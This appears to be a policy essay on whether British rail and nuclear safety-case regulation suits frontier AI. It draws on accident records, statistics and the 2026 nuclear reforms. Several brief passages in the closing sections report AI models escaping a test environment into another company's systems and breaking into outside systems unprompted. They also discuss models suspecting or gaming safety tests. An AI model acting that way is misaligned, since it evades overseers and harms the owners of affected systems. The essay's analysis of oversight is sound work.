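British Rail, the state railway, ran both the track and the trains. In 1994 the government began to break it up for privatisation, giving the track and signals to a company called Railtrack and the trains to many separate operators. The Railways (Safety Case) Regulations 1994 addressed the danger that nobody would be responsible for how these parts worked together. Each train operator had to persuade Railtrack to accept its safety case, and Railtrack had to persuade the HSE to accept its own.

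Railtrack knew the network, but it earned most of its income from the track charges that train operators paid, so it was judging its own customers' safety cases. An AI law would create the same conflict of interest if it let a developer approve the safety cases of businesses that build on its model.

*The Railways (Safety Case) Regulations 2000* moved the decision on whether to accept operators' safety cases to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) from 31 December 2000. Railtrack still had to scrutinise each operator's safety case, obtain an assessment from an independent body and send the HSE a recommendation. The HSE had to give reasons if it disagreed with Railtrack. Companies had to review their safety cases at least every three years and needed the HSE's acceptance before making a material revision.

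### Ladbroke Grove and Hatfield

On 5 October 1999 a Thames Trains commuter service leaving London's Paddington station passed a red signal, SN109, and collided head-on with a high-speed train at Ladbroke Grove. The crash killed 31 people and injured more than 350, according to the Office of Rail and Road (ORR). Railtrack had accepted Thames Trains' safety case, and the HSE had accepted Railtrack's.

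The danger at SN109 was already known. Thompsons' *Cullen 2 Railtrack 0*, a trade union law firm's commentary, notes that this was the ninth time in just over five years that a driver had passed the signal at red. Investigators of the earlier incidents had recommended improvements. *Greater use of railways saves lives, lots of them* recounts an interview in which Gerald Corbett, who ran Railtrack at the time, said one recommendation was for a signal sighting committee, which checks whether drivers can see a signal properly. According to the same article, this was never carried out because the companies involved did not coordinate.

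Lord Cullen, who had led the Piper Alpha inquiry, also led this one. In his first report he criticised Railtrack's "lamentable failure" to act on recommendations from two earlier incidents, one of them at SN109, The Independent reported. He also found "continuing failures" at Thames Trains. He thought better-trained signallers might have sent an emergency message soon enough to stop the commuter train before it reached the other train's path.

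At Ladbroke Grove the companies had repeatedly identified the hazard but had not controlled it. A reviewer who read only Railtrack's procedures for investigating red-signal incidents might well have found them adequate. To discover the problem, the reviewer would have had to ask what Railtrack had done about each recommendation.

Cullen's second report, on safety management and regulation, appeared on 20 September 2001. The government immediately accepted all 74 of its recommendations, according to Railway Gazette's *Safety regulation to be expanded*. Thompsons considers the chapter on management and safety culture the most important. Cullen did not recommend abolishing safety cases. His main proposals were for the organisations around them, including an independent accident investigator and an industry safety body separate from Railtrack. Railtrack's safety and standards department became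 independent and later turned into the Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB), according to Ian Maxwell, who worked there.

On 17 October 2000, before Cullen had reported, a rail broke under an express train at Hatfield, north of London, and four people died. Railtrack had known for months that the rail was faulty, but a planned replacement had not gone ahead. The Independent's *Who on earth would want to run the trains after this?* suggests that managers were reluctant to close the line because Railtrack would have owed the train operators compensation. The 2000 regulations were not yet in force, so Hatfield is not evidence against them. But like Ladbroke Grove, it shows that a company with an accepted safety case could leave a known danger uncorrected.

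### Why certificates replaced safety cases

A 2004 European directive on railway safety required the government to change the law. The directive aimed to open up a single European rail market, partly by giving every country the same system of safety certificates. According to the Department for Transport's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety) Regulations* (2006), officials had further reasons for the change. They wanted to merge three sets of regulations into one, carry out Cullen's outstanding recommendations on safety-critical work and reduce bureaucracy. They also wanted inspectors to spend less time assessing safety cases and more time checking "on the ground" that companies were controlling their risks.

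These reasons did not include a failure of safety cases to prevent accidents. The department described the old and new systems as "broadly comparable in intention and effect" and did not expect a sudden improvement in safety. After 30 September 2006, *The Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety) Regulations 2006* required main-line train operators to hold certificates and main-line track managers to hold authorisations.

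| | Safety case (2000 regulations) | Certificate or authorisation (2006 regulations) |
|---|---|---|
| What the regulator accepts | The company's "case for health and safety" | The company's safety management system, and its arrangements for the particular network |
| Permission needed before operating | Yes | Yes |
| How long it lasts | No expiry date, but a review at least every three years | Up to five years |
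| Major changes | The regulator must accept them first | The company must notify the regulator, but needs no formal agreement |
| Power to revoke | None | Yes, if the company no longer meets the conditions |

Much of the safety case regime survived. The old safety cases already had to describe a safety management system, and companies still had to satisfy a regulator before running trains. The regulator lost its advance control over major changes but gained the power to revoke a certificate. However, companies no longer had to make an overall case that their operations were safe, which is the requirement that matters most to advocates of safety cases for AI.

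Railtrack's successor, Network Rail, objected instead to losing the old legal requirement that train operators comply with its safety case. The government dropped that requirement because the directive treated all the companies as equal partners with a duty to cooperate.

The Department for Transport's *Post Implementation Review of the Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety)* concluded in 2016 that the new regulations were working well. In a survey for the review, 71% of the 56 respondents agreed. Most respondents represented companies subject to the regulations, so the survey is better evidence that the system was workable than that it prevented accidents.

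### Safety cases, equipment and the long-run trend

The table groups data from *Fatal train accidents on Britain's main line railways* (2020) by Andrew Evans, a transport risk specialist at Imperial College London. It covers fatal collisions, derailments and overruns, but not collisions with road vehicles. The last column gives the number of accidents that automatic train protection (ATP) could have prevented. ATP continuously monitors a train and brakes it if it is going too fast for the track or the signals ahead.

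| Period | System in force | Fatal accidents | Accidents per billion train-km | Preventable by ATP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1967–76 | State railway | 39 | 8.8 | 16 |
| 1977–86 | State railway | 21 | 5.1 | 8 |
| 1987–91 | State railway | 10 | 4.7 | 4 |
| 1992–96 | Safety cases from 1994 | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| 1997–2001 | Safety cases | 3 | 1.2 | 2 |
| 2002–06 | Safety cases, then certificates | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
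| 2007–19 | Certificates | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |

The accident rate had roughly halved before any railway company needed a safety case. In *The economics of railway safety*, Evans (2013) extended British Rail's 5% yearly improvement beyond 1993 to see whether privatisation changed the trend. The extended trend predicted 10.8 fatal train accidents from 1994 to 2003. There were nine, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance. Fatal accidents to individuals, such as workers struck by trains, fell further below the trend, to 209 rather than the predicted 319.

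*Rail safety and rail privatisation in Britain* (Evans, 2007) found no evidence that privatisation had made the railway less safe. Its one adverse result was that more people died in collisions and derailments than the trend predicted, because the Ladbroke Grove crash was unusually severe.

This comparison cannot isolate the effect of safety cases, because they began in the same year as privatisation. Advocates could reasonably suggest that safety cases offset new dangers created by breaking up British Rail, leaving the trend unchanged. The figures would look the same if neither change had made much difference.

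Railways outside Britain improved at a similar pace. Evans estimates that the rate of fatal train accidents fell by 5.5% a year in Britain from 1967 to 2003 and by 6.3% a year in the European Union from 1990 to 2009. Most EU countries never had British-style railway safety cases, and neither did Japan, where the rate of all train accidents, fatal or not, fell by 6.5% a year from 1971 to 2006. According to PACTS, a British transport safety group, Evans found that the European improvements were spread across the different causes of accidents. The wider decline therefore probably did not result from one device or one country's law.

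In 1995 the British government decided against installing automatic train protection (ATP) across the rail network. Evans estimates that ATP would have cost £482 million over 20 years and produced safety benefits worth £57 million, a ratio of about 8.5 to 1. The Health and Safety Executive advised that it was not reasonably practicable. ATP would have been compulsory if the rule had been to reject a safety measure only when its cost was more than ten times its benefit, but the risk to train passengers was far too small to justify a threshold that high.

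The industry developed a simpler alternative, the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), which brakes trains that approach certain signals too fast or pass them at red. TPWS also failed an ordinary cost-benefit test, with costs of about £550 million against safety benefits of £99 million. Regulations in 1999 required it anyway, which Evans says "sidestepped" the question of whether TPWS was reasonably practicable. Companies installed it across the network in 2002 and 2003. From then until the end of 2019, Britain had no fatal accident of the kind that ATP would have prevented.

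TPWS is the clearest success in the rail figures, and it came from a prescriptive law that required companies to fit a named type of equipment, whatever their safety cases contained. The rule would pass Robens's test, because both the problem and the remedy were easy to describe. Few hazards of frontier AI yet have a remedy that officials could specify so precisely.

However, TPWS cannot explain the whole improvement. If the 5% yearly decline had continued, Britain would have had roughly eight fatal train accidents from 2007 to 2019, but it had one. ATP could have prevented about 40% of the accidents since 1967, so TPWS might account for three of the seven that did not happen. Better track maintenance, newer trains, good management and luck could have contributed to the rest. Habits that companies learned from writing safety cases could also have helped, but the figures cannot show how much.

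### Whether safety worsened after 2006

The figures to 2019 show no sign that abolishing safety cases made train crashes more likely. After a derailment in 2007, the railway went twelve calendar years without a fatal collision, derailment or overrun. This is good evidence that a railway can be very safe without a legal duty to write safety cases. It is weaker evidence that safety cases had been unnecessary, because the new system kept much of the old one and equipment installed earlier continued to work.

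The record has been worse since then. In August 2020 three people died when a train derailed at Carmont, in Scotland, after heavy rain washed debris onto the track. ORR's *Annual Report of Health and Safety on Britain's Railways* describes continuing work on the lessons of Carmont and on the danger that extreme weather poses to earthworks. RSSB's *Train operations* recorded 16 potentially high-risk train accidents in 2023/24, two more than the year before, and three years of increases in signals passed at danger.

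The Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), the independent investigator set up after Cullen's inquiry, investigated a relatively high number of fatal accidents in 2025. RAIB's *Annual Report for 2025* nevertheless describes a big improvement over 20 years and credits the combination of an independent regulator, an independent investigator and companies responsible for their own risks. RAIB is part of this system, so it is hardly a neutral judge of it. The recent accidents came so long after 2006 that they would be difficult to blame on the end of safety cases.

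### What the rail citation can still support

In 2024, Buhl and colleagues cited the 2000 regulations as a current example of regulators using safety cases, but new regulations had replaced them in 2006. The 2006 regulations remain in force, and ORR (2021) has published a consolidated text with the amendments made when Britain left the European Union.

The rail example can still support the historical claim that a safety case regime was feasible. For twelve years, British law required a newly divided industry with many private companies to produce safety cases, and for about half of that time a public regulator decided whether to accept each one. The example can also support requiring companies to get permission before they operate, since that part of the system survived. It does not show that British railways now rely on a safety case regime, or that safety cases caused the fall in accidents.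 The 2006 change was not an official verdict that safety cases did not work.

Advocates who want a current railway example could use New Zealand, where NZTA's *How do I structure a safety case* explains how operators can comply with the country's Railways Act. European engineers also write safety cases for individual signalling systems. These are closer to what Buhl and colleagues propose because each covers a particular system, whereas the British regulations required one for a company's whole operation.

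The present British certificate is closer to official approval of an AI company's safety framework. A regulator using this approach would examine how a developer finds and controls risks, approve those arrangements for up to five years, and withdraw approval if the developer stopped following them. The developer could release new models without submitting a safety case for each one. That might suit an industry that changes its products every few weeks, but the regulator would not get the separate argument for each model's safety that advocates of safety cases want.

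## What the nuclear record shows

Unlike the railways, the nuclear industry never gave up safety cases. It has the best reputation of the three industries, largely because no licensed British reactor has had a major release of radioactivity. Fingleton, who criticises most other aspects of British nuclear regulation, calls the sector's safety record excellent.

The 1957 Windscale fire does not contradict the claim, because it happened in a military reactor two years before licensing began. After the fire, farmers had to pour away milk from about 500 square kilometres of countryside. Nothing comparable has happened at a British reactor since. Whether licensing and safety cases are the reason depends partly on how many accidents would have happened under a worse system.

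### How much a clean record proves

A reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)'s *United Kingdom* page lists 45 power reactors that have supplied the grid since 1956, nine of which still do. Counting each from its connection to its closure gives just under 1,700 reactor-years by the end of 2026. The same count for early 1983 gives almost exactly the "some 600 reactor years" that a minister reported to Parliament that March (Hansard (1983)).

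Roughly 170 of these reactor-years come from state-owned reactors that did not yet need a licence. Licensed reactors ran for the remaining 1,500 or so without a major release.

Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate an upper limit for the accident rate when a record contains no accidents. If the chance of an accident in one reactor-year is *p*, the chance of having none in *N* reactor-years is about e^(−*pN*). This falls below 5% when *pN* exceeds about 3, so an accident-free record gives 95% confidence that *p* is no higher than about 3/*N*. For 1,500 reactor-years, the limit is 1 in 500.

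A rate of 1 in 500 would be dreadful. Britain had more than 30 reactors in the 1980s, and at that rate they would have had a major release about every 15 years. The record rules out anything much worse than this, but it can hardly distinguish among the better possibilities:

| True chance of a major release, per reactor-year | Chance of seeing none in 1,500 reactor-years |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Less than 1 in a million |
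| 1 in 500 | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 22% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 86% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.85% |

Britain's record of 1,500 reactor-years without a major release would not be surprising for a country with an average accident rate. The world's power reactors have operated for more than 20,000 reactor-years, and four of them have had major releases, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011. At that rate, about 1 per 5,000 reactor-years, a country would have about a 75% chance of operating for 1,500 reactor-years without a major release, whether or not its law required safety cases.

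### Where the smaller numbers come from

The accident frequencies claimed in safety cases are far lower than 1 in 500. ONR's assessment principles set an objective of no more than one in a million a year for accidents that would give someone outside the site a dose above 1,000 millisieverts. Even the upper level, which a new plant should at least meet, is 1 in 10,000 a year. Confirming the one-in-a-million figure from the record alone would take three million reactor-years without such an accident, or more than 300,000 years of operation by Britain's nine reactors.

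Engineers therefore calculate these figures from parts whose failures they can count, as they do on the railways. Suppose a reactor loses its outside electricity supply once in ten years, its backup generators fail to start one time in 1,000, and a last-resort cooling system then fails one time in 100. Multiplying the three gives one accident in a million years. Staff can test the generators repeatedly, so there is some evidence for the 1 in 1,000 figure even though nobody has ever seen the whole sequence.

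Multiplying failure probabilities works only if the failures are independent. At Fukushima, a tsunami cut off the plant's cooling and flooded most of its backup generators at the same time. A calculation that treated those failures as separate would have greatly underestimated the chance of both happening together, and decades of accident-free operation would not have revealed the mistake. Much of the work of ONR's specialists is looking for shared causes like this, such as the earthquake they worried about at Hunterston.

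The nuclear industry's clean record is consistent with its low risk estimates, but it would also be consistent with risks a hundred times higher than ONR's objective. The record therefore does not confirm the estimates, though advocates sometimes speak as if it did. The best reason to believe them is the engineering behind them, which outsiders can judge only by examining the safety cases.

### The American comparison

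If safety cases made reactors safer than detailed rules do, countries that rely on rules should have had more accidents. The United States is the obvious comparison. Fingleton classes Britain, Canada and Finland as mainly goal-setting and the United States and Brazil as traditionally rules-based, but notes that every large nuclear country mixes the two approaches.

American reactors have operated for about 5,000 reactor-years. Their worst accident was at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, when about half of a reactor's core melted. The containment building held, and little radioactivity escaped. The United States has a clean record by the same measure as Britain does, across three times as many reactor-years.

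If we count core meltdowns instead, the United States has had one and licensed British reactors have had none. This is weak evidence that Britain is safer, because American reactors have operated for many more years in total. If the risk for each year a reactor operates were the same in both countries, and only one meltdown occurred, there would be about a 77% chance of it happening in the United States.

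Britain and the United States differ in their reactors as well as their rules. Of the 45 British power reactors on the IAEA's list, 41 are gas-cooled, while American power stations mostly use water-cooled designs. A gas-cooled core contains a large mass of graphite, which heats up slowly if cooling fails and gives operators more time to respond. British reactors might therefore have fewer severe accidents under any legal system. They also have their own problems, such as the cracked graphite bricks that led to Hunterston's closure.

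The comparison refutes the claim that a country needs British-style safety cases to avoid a nuclear disaster, but it cannot show which system is safer. The two systems are also converging. The American regulator is moving towards goal-based regulation for advanced reactors, and Fingleton wants Britain to set up a Commission for Nuclear Regulation, citing the American commission as one of his models.

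### The leak at THORP

Sellafield, on the same site as Windscale, has a much worse record than the power stations. It reprocesses and stores nuclear material, so a count of reactor-years leaves out most of its risk. In 1983, when the site was already licensed, a discharge contaminated nearby beaches, and officials warned the public to keep off them.

The most instructive failure was a leak at THORP, a plant that dissolved used reactor fuel in nitric acid to recover uranium and plutonium. The company discovered the leak in April 2005. A pipe had broken where it joined a tank. The tank hung free so that staff could weigh its contents, and its movement during operation had fatigued the metal. About 83,000 litres of liquid had leaked onto the floor of a sealed cell, containing about 20 tonnes of uranium and 160 kilograms of plutonium.

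Nobody was hurt, and the liquid stayed inside the plant because the designers had lined the cell with stainless steel in case of a leak. But the pipe had probably failed completely by January 2005 and may have begun leaking the previous summer. Staff had grown used to discounting the readings from an unreliable gauge in the cell, and they did not follow up samples that contained uranium. According to the official investigation, people at THORP thought of it as a new plant where such a leak would not happen.

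The operator admitted breaching three licence conditions, including the one that requires safety devices to be in good working order, and a court fined it £500,000 in 2006. The steel lining contained the leak without anyone having to act, but the leak detection, which depended on people noticing a warning and acting on it, failed for months. A safety case for an AI model would have the same weakness if it relied on staff reading a monitoring system's alerts. A developer could test for this by planting false incidents and timing the response.

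### Sites under closer watch

ONR places each site at one of three levels of attention: routine, enhanced or significantly enhanced. *Nuclear regulator says sector safe and secure but calls for stronger leadership* (nuclear-news, 2026) summarises the annual report that the chief nuclear inspector, Mike Finnerty, published in October 2026. He judged that the industry operated safely and securely but that its performance varied too much. Rates of ordinary workplace accidents and incidents were above the industry's long-term average.

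Hartlepool, an EDF power station with gas-cooled reactors from the 1980s, is at ONR's highest level of attention. ONR first increased its attention there because of workplace safety, the number of incidents and "the production of nuclear safety cases" (Pashby, 2026, *Thirty six incidents reported at Hartlepool nuclear power plant since 2025*). In 2025 it served an improvement notice after a release of steam damaged a worker's hearing. In March 2026 it raised the site to the highest level, called significantly enhanced attention. ONR (2026) inspected the site that month and rated its management systems red, the worst rating, and its handling of incidents, supervision and maintenance amber.

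These problems concern falls, burns and management more than the reactors. EDF reported 36 incidents between January 2025 and May 2026, of which 35 had no safety significance on the scale used for nuclear events, and ONR still considers Hartlepool safe to operate. But ONR had concerns about the production of safety cases even at a station that has run for four decades, so a new AI developer should expect to find producing them hard.

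Finnerty also criticised industrial safety at Sellafield. *Sellafield safety incidents revealed in new ONR report* (Shield, 2026) describes lead shielding blocks that fell about six metres, a damaged container of special nuclear material, and a crane rope that fell near workers. In September, a compressor supplying air to people in protective suits failed, its backup failed too, and the people in the suits had to evacuate. This is a small example of the problem with multiplying failure rates, since a backup helps much less if it tends to fail when the main system does.

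Dounreay, a former experimental reactor site on the north coast of Scotland, remains in enhanced attention for safety. ONR's *Chief Nuclear Inspector's annual report on Great Britain's nuclear industry* (2025) had already identified Dounreay and the operating reactors as needing attention the year before, so these problems have persisted. But sites do improve. ONR's annual report for 2025/26 records that Devonport dockyard, where the Navy's submarines are maintained, returned to routine attention.

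This list is evidence that safety cases do not guarantee good management. The regulator did find the problems, publish them and increase its inspections before anything worse happened, but that depended on having staff at the sites. The record also depends on honest reporting by the companies, and Finnerty found that some incident reports were late and that sites disagreed about what they had to report.

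### Long documents and their costs

Fingleton's main criticism of British nuclear safety cases is that many companies write them to pass the regulator's review at the first attempt, when they are supposed to write them to understand their own plants. Companies add detail that might prevent questions, but this gives the regulator more to read and more to ask about. Consultants do much of the work for both the companies and the regulator, and Fingleton thinks they have little reason to keep the documents short.

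A project needs approvals from several bodies, each with its own paperwork, and the safety cases, environmental assessments and planning applications together often run to tens of thousands of pages. Fingleton warns that people may be unable to see the main dangers among so much technical detail, though he does not trace an accident to this. If he is right, the length is a safety problem as well as an expense, because operators need to know which limits matter.

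Some of the caution rests only on companies' assumptions about what the regulator wants. One company told the taskforce that it had rejected a modular manufacturing method that could have saved substantial time and money, partly because it thought the regulator would dislike it. The regulator said nobody had asked it about the method.

The clearest costs were at Winfrith, a closed reactor site in Dorset. Specialist contractors had spent four years removing asbestos under an approved plan when responsibility passed to a different regulator. The approval lapsed, and the site's operator had to get its own asbestos licence even though its contractor already held one. The work did not change, but the 12-month delay cost about £4 million, and postponing the next phase cost a further £4.5 million. This is good evidence of waste from overlapping regulators but weak evidence against safety cases,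 because the dispute was about an asbestos licence.

Fingleton also calls Britain the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects, though he acknowledges that regulation is only part of the reason. Britain has not completed a reactor since Sizewell B in 1995, so its builders have had little chance to apply lessons from one project to the next.

Good practice in government is to have three lines of defence: the people who manage a risk, a separate team that checks how they do so, and internal auditors. The regulator is separate from all three. Fingleton found that in the military nuclear programme the second and third lines repeat technical analysis that the reactor designer, Rolls-Royce, has already done, and that the regulator has come to act as one of the lines. He wants the first line to do most of the technical review and the others to concentrate on whether the process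 works.

The duplication has some value. Three organisations were also involved in the Nimrod's safety case, and the independent adviser signed it off without reading the reports. A second engineer who reworked the analysis of the hot-air duct might have saved the aircraft, while an auditor checking the process might have found the paperwork complete. Fingleton's plan keeps some targeted checks in high-risk areas, and how well they work will depend largely on who chooses those areas.

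Radov and colleagues heard a more favourable account when they studied ONR's economic effect in 2016, particularly at Sellafield. The improvement at Sellafield dates from 2014, when six organisations, including the site's operator, its owner and ONR, began meeting regularly to remove obstacles to urgent clean-up work. Fingleton praises the same arrangement and wants it used more widely, so the two accounts conflict less than they seem to.

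Better regulation has not solved Sellafield's other problems. ONR's *Satisfactory performance in UK nuclear industry reports regulator* (2025) says that progress at the site's old ponds and silos was slowing because of technical difficulties, suppliers and unreliable equipment.

### The reforms of 2026

Fingleton's fifth recommendation was to "reset" safety cases by March 2026. Company leaders would agree early with regulators to keep the cases simple, staff closest to the hazards would lead the removal of redundant checks, and inspectors would challenge needless complexity as well as missing evidence. He did not propose abolishing safety cases or ending ONR's power to refuse permission.

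In its March 2026 plan, the government accepted all 47 recommendations, according to *Reforming nuclear regulation* (Innovation News Network, 2026), in which ONR explains its response. ONR has become the interim lead regulator for nuclear fission, coordinating six regulatory bodies until Parliament can legislate for the new commission. The government has also committed to merging the defence regulator into ONR.

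The recommendations have been carried out more slowly than they were accepted. Wangmo reported that only 10 of the 47 had made significant headway by late September, and ONR's revised assessment principles are due in December. It is too early to tell whether safety cases are getting shorter. ONR's guidance can permit shorter ones, but companies that fear a refusal may keep writing long ones.

The tone has changed faster. In its corporate plan for 2026/27, ONR promises to be "less risk-averse" and to cut bureaucracy. In the autumn the chancellor, John Healey, asked regulators and companies to report what they were doing about excessive caution. ONR's *UK nuclear industry leaders unite in response to Chancellor's call* (2026) describes a joint reply from a new forum of the industry's chief executives. Finnerty, who is both ONR's chief executive and its chief inspector, signed the reply.

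Pashby (2026), *Former nuclear chief inspector ‘uncomfortable’ with letter sent to chancellor*, quotes a former chief nuclear inspector who objected to the letter and doubted that a regulator "can have a shared purpose with the industry". One letter does not prove that ONR has lost its independence, and regulator and industry can reasonably agree that a process wastes time. But one person now both decides whether to stop a company's project and signs letters on behalf of its chief executive. Lord Cullen recommended moving offshore safety away from the department that promoted oil production. Some people raised a similar worry with Fingleton about placing ONR under the energy department, and he left it where it was.

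Stirling and Johnstone challenge the premise of the reforms, objecting that the taskforce took the value of nuclear power for granted. If nuclear power were a poor investment for other reasons, lighter regulation would not make it a good one, and the high cost of safety cases would matter less in judging them.

### What the rebuilding means for advocates

The taskforce used the language of systemic failure to describe a failure to build things quickly and cheaply. An opponent of safety cases for AI could misread this as their oldest user declaring them a failure. But the taskforce found no decline in nuclear safety, kept the safety case, and asked companies to take it more seriously as their own document. Nuclear regulators are trying to repair their safety cases rather than drop them, as British rail law did in 2006.

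The nuclear record cannot show that spending on the regime produced its safety. Advocates may argue that the regime was safe but expensive, and that AI could easily afford it. This reading fits the facts better, but it assumes that the spending produced the safety. On Fingleton's account, some of the spending achieved nothing, and the rest might have achieved less than a shorter document would have. AI developers face competition, so they would resist padding a safety case, but they might also resist the parts that matter.

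Advocates of the nuclear model should say which version they mean. The slow, cautious regime that ministers are now partly dismantling produced the clean record. The quicker version has no record yet and will take a very long time to build one. Suppose the true chance of a severe accident is 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year and the reforms double it by mistake. With ten reactors over 30 years, the chance of at least one accident would rise from 0.3% to 0.6%. Britain would almost certainly reach the 2050s without a severe accident, and ministers could cite that as evidence that the reforms were safe, even though they had doubled the risk.

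Anyone who wants to know sooner will have to look at lesser events that happen often enough to count, such as failed backups, ignored alarms and red inspection ratings. For that, incident reports, which Finnerty complained were late and inconsistent, need to improve before the rules change much further.

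## Which conditions of success frontier AI shares

Advocates who cite nuclear, offshore and rail regulation as models for frontier AI assume that AI shares the conditions that made it work. Nobody has measured which features of the older industries mattered, and accident records do not clearly show how much safety cases contributed. Six features probably helped, because each makes a safety argument easier to write, check or enforce, but frontier AI has none of them in full.

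| Condition | Example from the older industries | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded site or network | A nuclear licence names one site and the installations allowed there | Partly: a data centre has walls, but OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and into another company's systems |
| Hazards known from physics and past accidents | Reports had warned Piper Alpha's operator about a prolonged gas fire | Partly: cybercrime has a long record, while loss of control over an AI system has almost none |
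| Slow change | Hartlepool's reactors date from the 1980s | No: Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, and by early December British testers had reported on Mythos 5.2 |
| Agreed engineering practice | A British Standard covered the kind of pipework that failed at Flixborough | No: in January 2026 researchers were still classifying the basic types of safety argument |
| Trained assessors on both sides | ONR has more than 600 staff | Partly: most of the experts work for developers, and Britain's testers need the developers' consent |
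| An operator who can shut the plant down | EDF kept its Hunterston reactor shut for more than two years | Partly: a developer can withdraw a model that it hosts, but not one that people have downloaded |

It is easier to set an upper limit on physical hazards than to list them all. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how nuclear engineers choose worst credible events, such as the largest credible tsunami, and design the plant to cope with them. Operators can also judge the state of a reactor core from a few measurements of flow, temperature, pressure and nuclear activity. Bloomfield and Rushby think it may be difficult to list enough worst cases to cover the uses of AI. AI developers also have no single reading, like core temperature, that would show a model leaving its safe range.

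Cracked graphite behaves the same whether or not it is being inspected, but AI models might change their behaviour to pass tests. Buhl and colleagues warned of this in 2024, and said that safety cases might therefore increasingly need evidence about how models work internally, which even developers did not understand. Mythos 5.2 often suspected it was being tested, which makes this warning more pressing, although a model that suspects a test does not necessarily behave differently in it.

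The research literature reflects the lack of agreed practice. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) tries to sort the claims in AI safety cases. Some assert safety directly, some only under stated constraints, and some rest on what the system can or cannot do. An inspector could hardly apply relevant good practice while the basic terms are still unsettled.

Governments could supply some of the missing conditions. They could fund more assessors, for instance by charging developers as ONR charges nuclear companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that outside auditors read a company's own safety analyses as well as its raw test results, which would train both the auditors and the company's staff. However, laws cannot make the hazard well understood, and more inspectors would help less if nobody knew what evidence should satisfy them.

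### When safety cases beat fixed rules

Buhl and colleagues list six conditions that favour regulating companies by safety cases rather than fixed rules. In 2024 they thought it likely that rules for frontier AI would be hard to specify, that developers would know more than regulators, and that the law would cover few developers. They called it only "possible" that the risk was high, because experts disagreed.

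| Condition | Why it favours safety cases | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules are hard to specify | A rule may require the wrong measure | Holds: a rule that names a test loses value once models recognise the test |
| Rules are slow to change | Outdated measures stay compulsory | Probably holds: most of the draft SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months |
| Developers know more than regulators | Developers are better placed to choose the measures | Holds: British testers lost and regained early access to new models within weeks |
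| The risk is high | Higher compliance costs are worth paying | Stronger than in 2024: models have broken into outside systems without instructions to do so |
| There are few developers | The regulator can review each safety case thoroughly | Weaker: developers of downloadable models are close behind the leaders |
| Developers can afford the cost | Compliance is less likely to ruin them | Holds for the leaders: Anthropic chose to delay a training run by at least six weeks |

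Downloadable models are the main complication. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In October, Epoch AI had estimated the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. If a regulator took three months to assess a closed model, which is how long ONR often takes to make a decision, people might be able to download a comparable model by then.

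Frontier AI still roughly meets the condition of having few developers if only the companies that train frontier models are counted. There are few enough of them for regulators to know them all, though some are outside the reach of British or American law. Buhl and colleagues' definition of a developer excludes firms that merely build on other companies' models. But many more people could make a model more dangerous, because anyone with suitable computers can modify it once its weights are public.

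Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators use safety cases for frontier models, learn from them which precautions work, and turn those precautions into fixed rules for later models of similar ability. This would spare smaller companies the cost of a full safety case. But with three months between the frontier models and the later ones, the regulator would have to identify the precautions and write the rules faster than British or American legislators usually work.

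They also mention two factors that favour neither approach. One is the regulator's capacity, since it needs experts both to write fixed rules and to review each safety case. The other is whether companies want to evade the law, since those that do can exploit loopholes in rules or write persuasive but weak safety cases.

Meeting the six conditions shows that fixed rules would work badly for AI, but it does not show that safety cases would work well. If experts do not know which precautions reduce the risk, a rule-maker cannot choose the right ones, and a reviewer cannot reliably tell whether a developer has chosen them. Buhl and colleagues accept much of this and warn that safety cases may be inadvisable if nobody solves the problems of method and review, because the conclusions could be unreliable, biased and too widely trusted.

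### Where safety engineers would begin

Bloomfield and Rushby see three ways for AI assurance to go wrong: developers may address the wrong risks, use methods too weak for the risks they do address, or fail to explain their claims to the public. They compare AI with the way engineers develop a system such as an autopilot:

1. Describe the environment, including the aircraft, the weather and the people involved.
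2. State what the system must do.
3. Look for hazards, such as the nose pitching down without a command.
4. Write safety requirements to control those hazards.
5. Check that the requirements deal with every hazard, and revise them until they do.
6. Specify how the system will work.
7. Build it and verify that it meets its requirements.
8. Write the safety case for the whole process.

The first five steps are hard for a general-purpose model because its developer doesn't know where customers will use it. Specification and verification are hard because the developer doesn't understand in detail how the model works.

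Most AI safety testing is verification. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no modern aircraft has crashed because verification failed. They trace the accidents to requirements that did not cover a hazard, and often to mistakes earlier in development. Before the fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, engineers had not dealt with the danger of a fault in one sensor. An AI developer could make a similar mistake by testing a model thoroughly for help with weapons but never considering what it might do to a hospital's computers.

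Even good test results need interpretation. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish what engineers measured from what they want to know, and ask for a theory that connects the two. A developer may have found that a model failed 200 laboratory tasks, but want to know that the model cannot help a novice make a pathogen. To infer the second from the first, the developer needs reasons to believe that the tasks cover the important skills, that the model performed as well as it could, and that users will not find better ways to prompt it.

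Some nuclear arguments avoid this problem. A civil reactor cannot explode like an atomic bomb because its core does not contain enough suitable material, which is a much stronger argument than an estimate that such an explosion is improbable. An inability argument for an AI model has a similar form but rests on tests instead of physics, and tests show only what the testers managed to get the model to do.

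Besides guards, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend studying representative uses in detail, not only the worst imaginable ones. They also warn that a minor risk may become intolerable when an AI system repeats it on a vast scale.

### Starting from the use

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded) extends the focus on use. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues first consider who benefits from an AI system and who bears its risks. They then examine the whole system in its setting, such as a hospital with its staff and procedures, before examining the model inside it.

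In one example, an AI system learned to recommend doses of a drug that raises blood pressure in patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Clinicians knew that a sudden large change of dose could harm a patient. The original model recommended such a change in 35% of cases, whereas clinicians made one in 3%. The researchers altered the information the model used and penalised large changes during training, which reduced the model's rate to 8%. They could do this because they knew the patients, the drug and the hazard before they finished the design.

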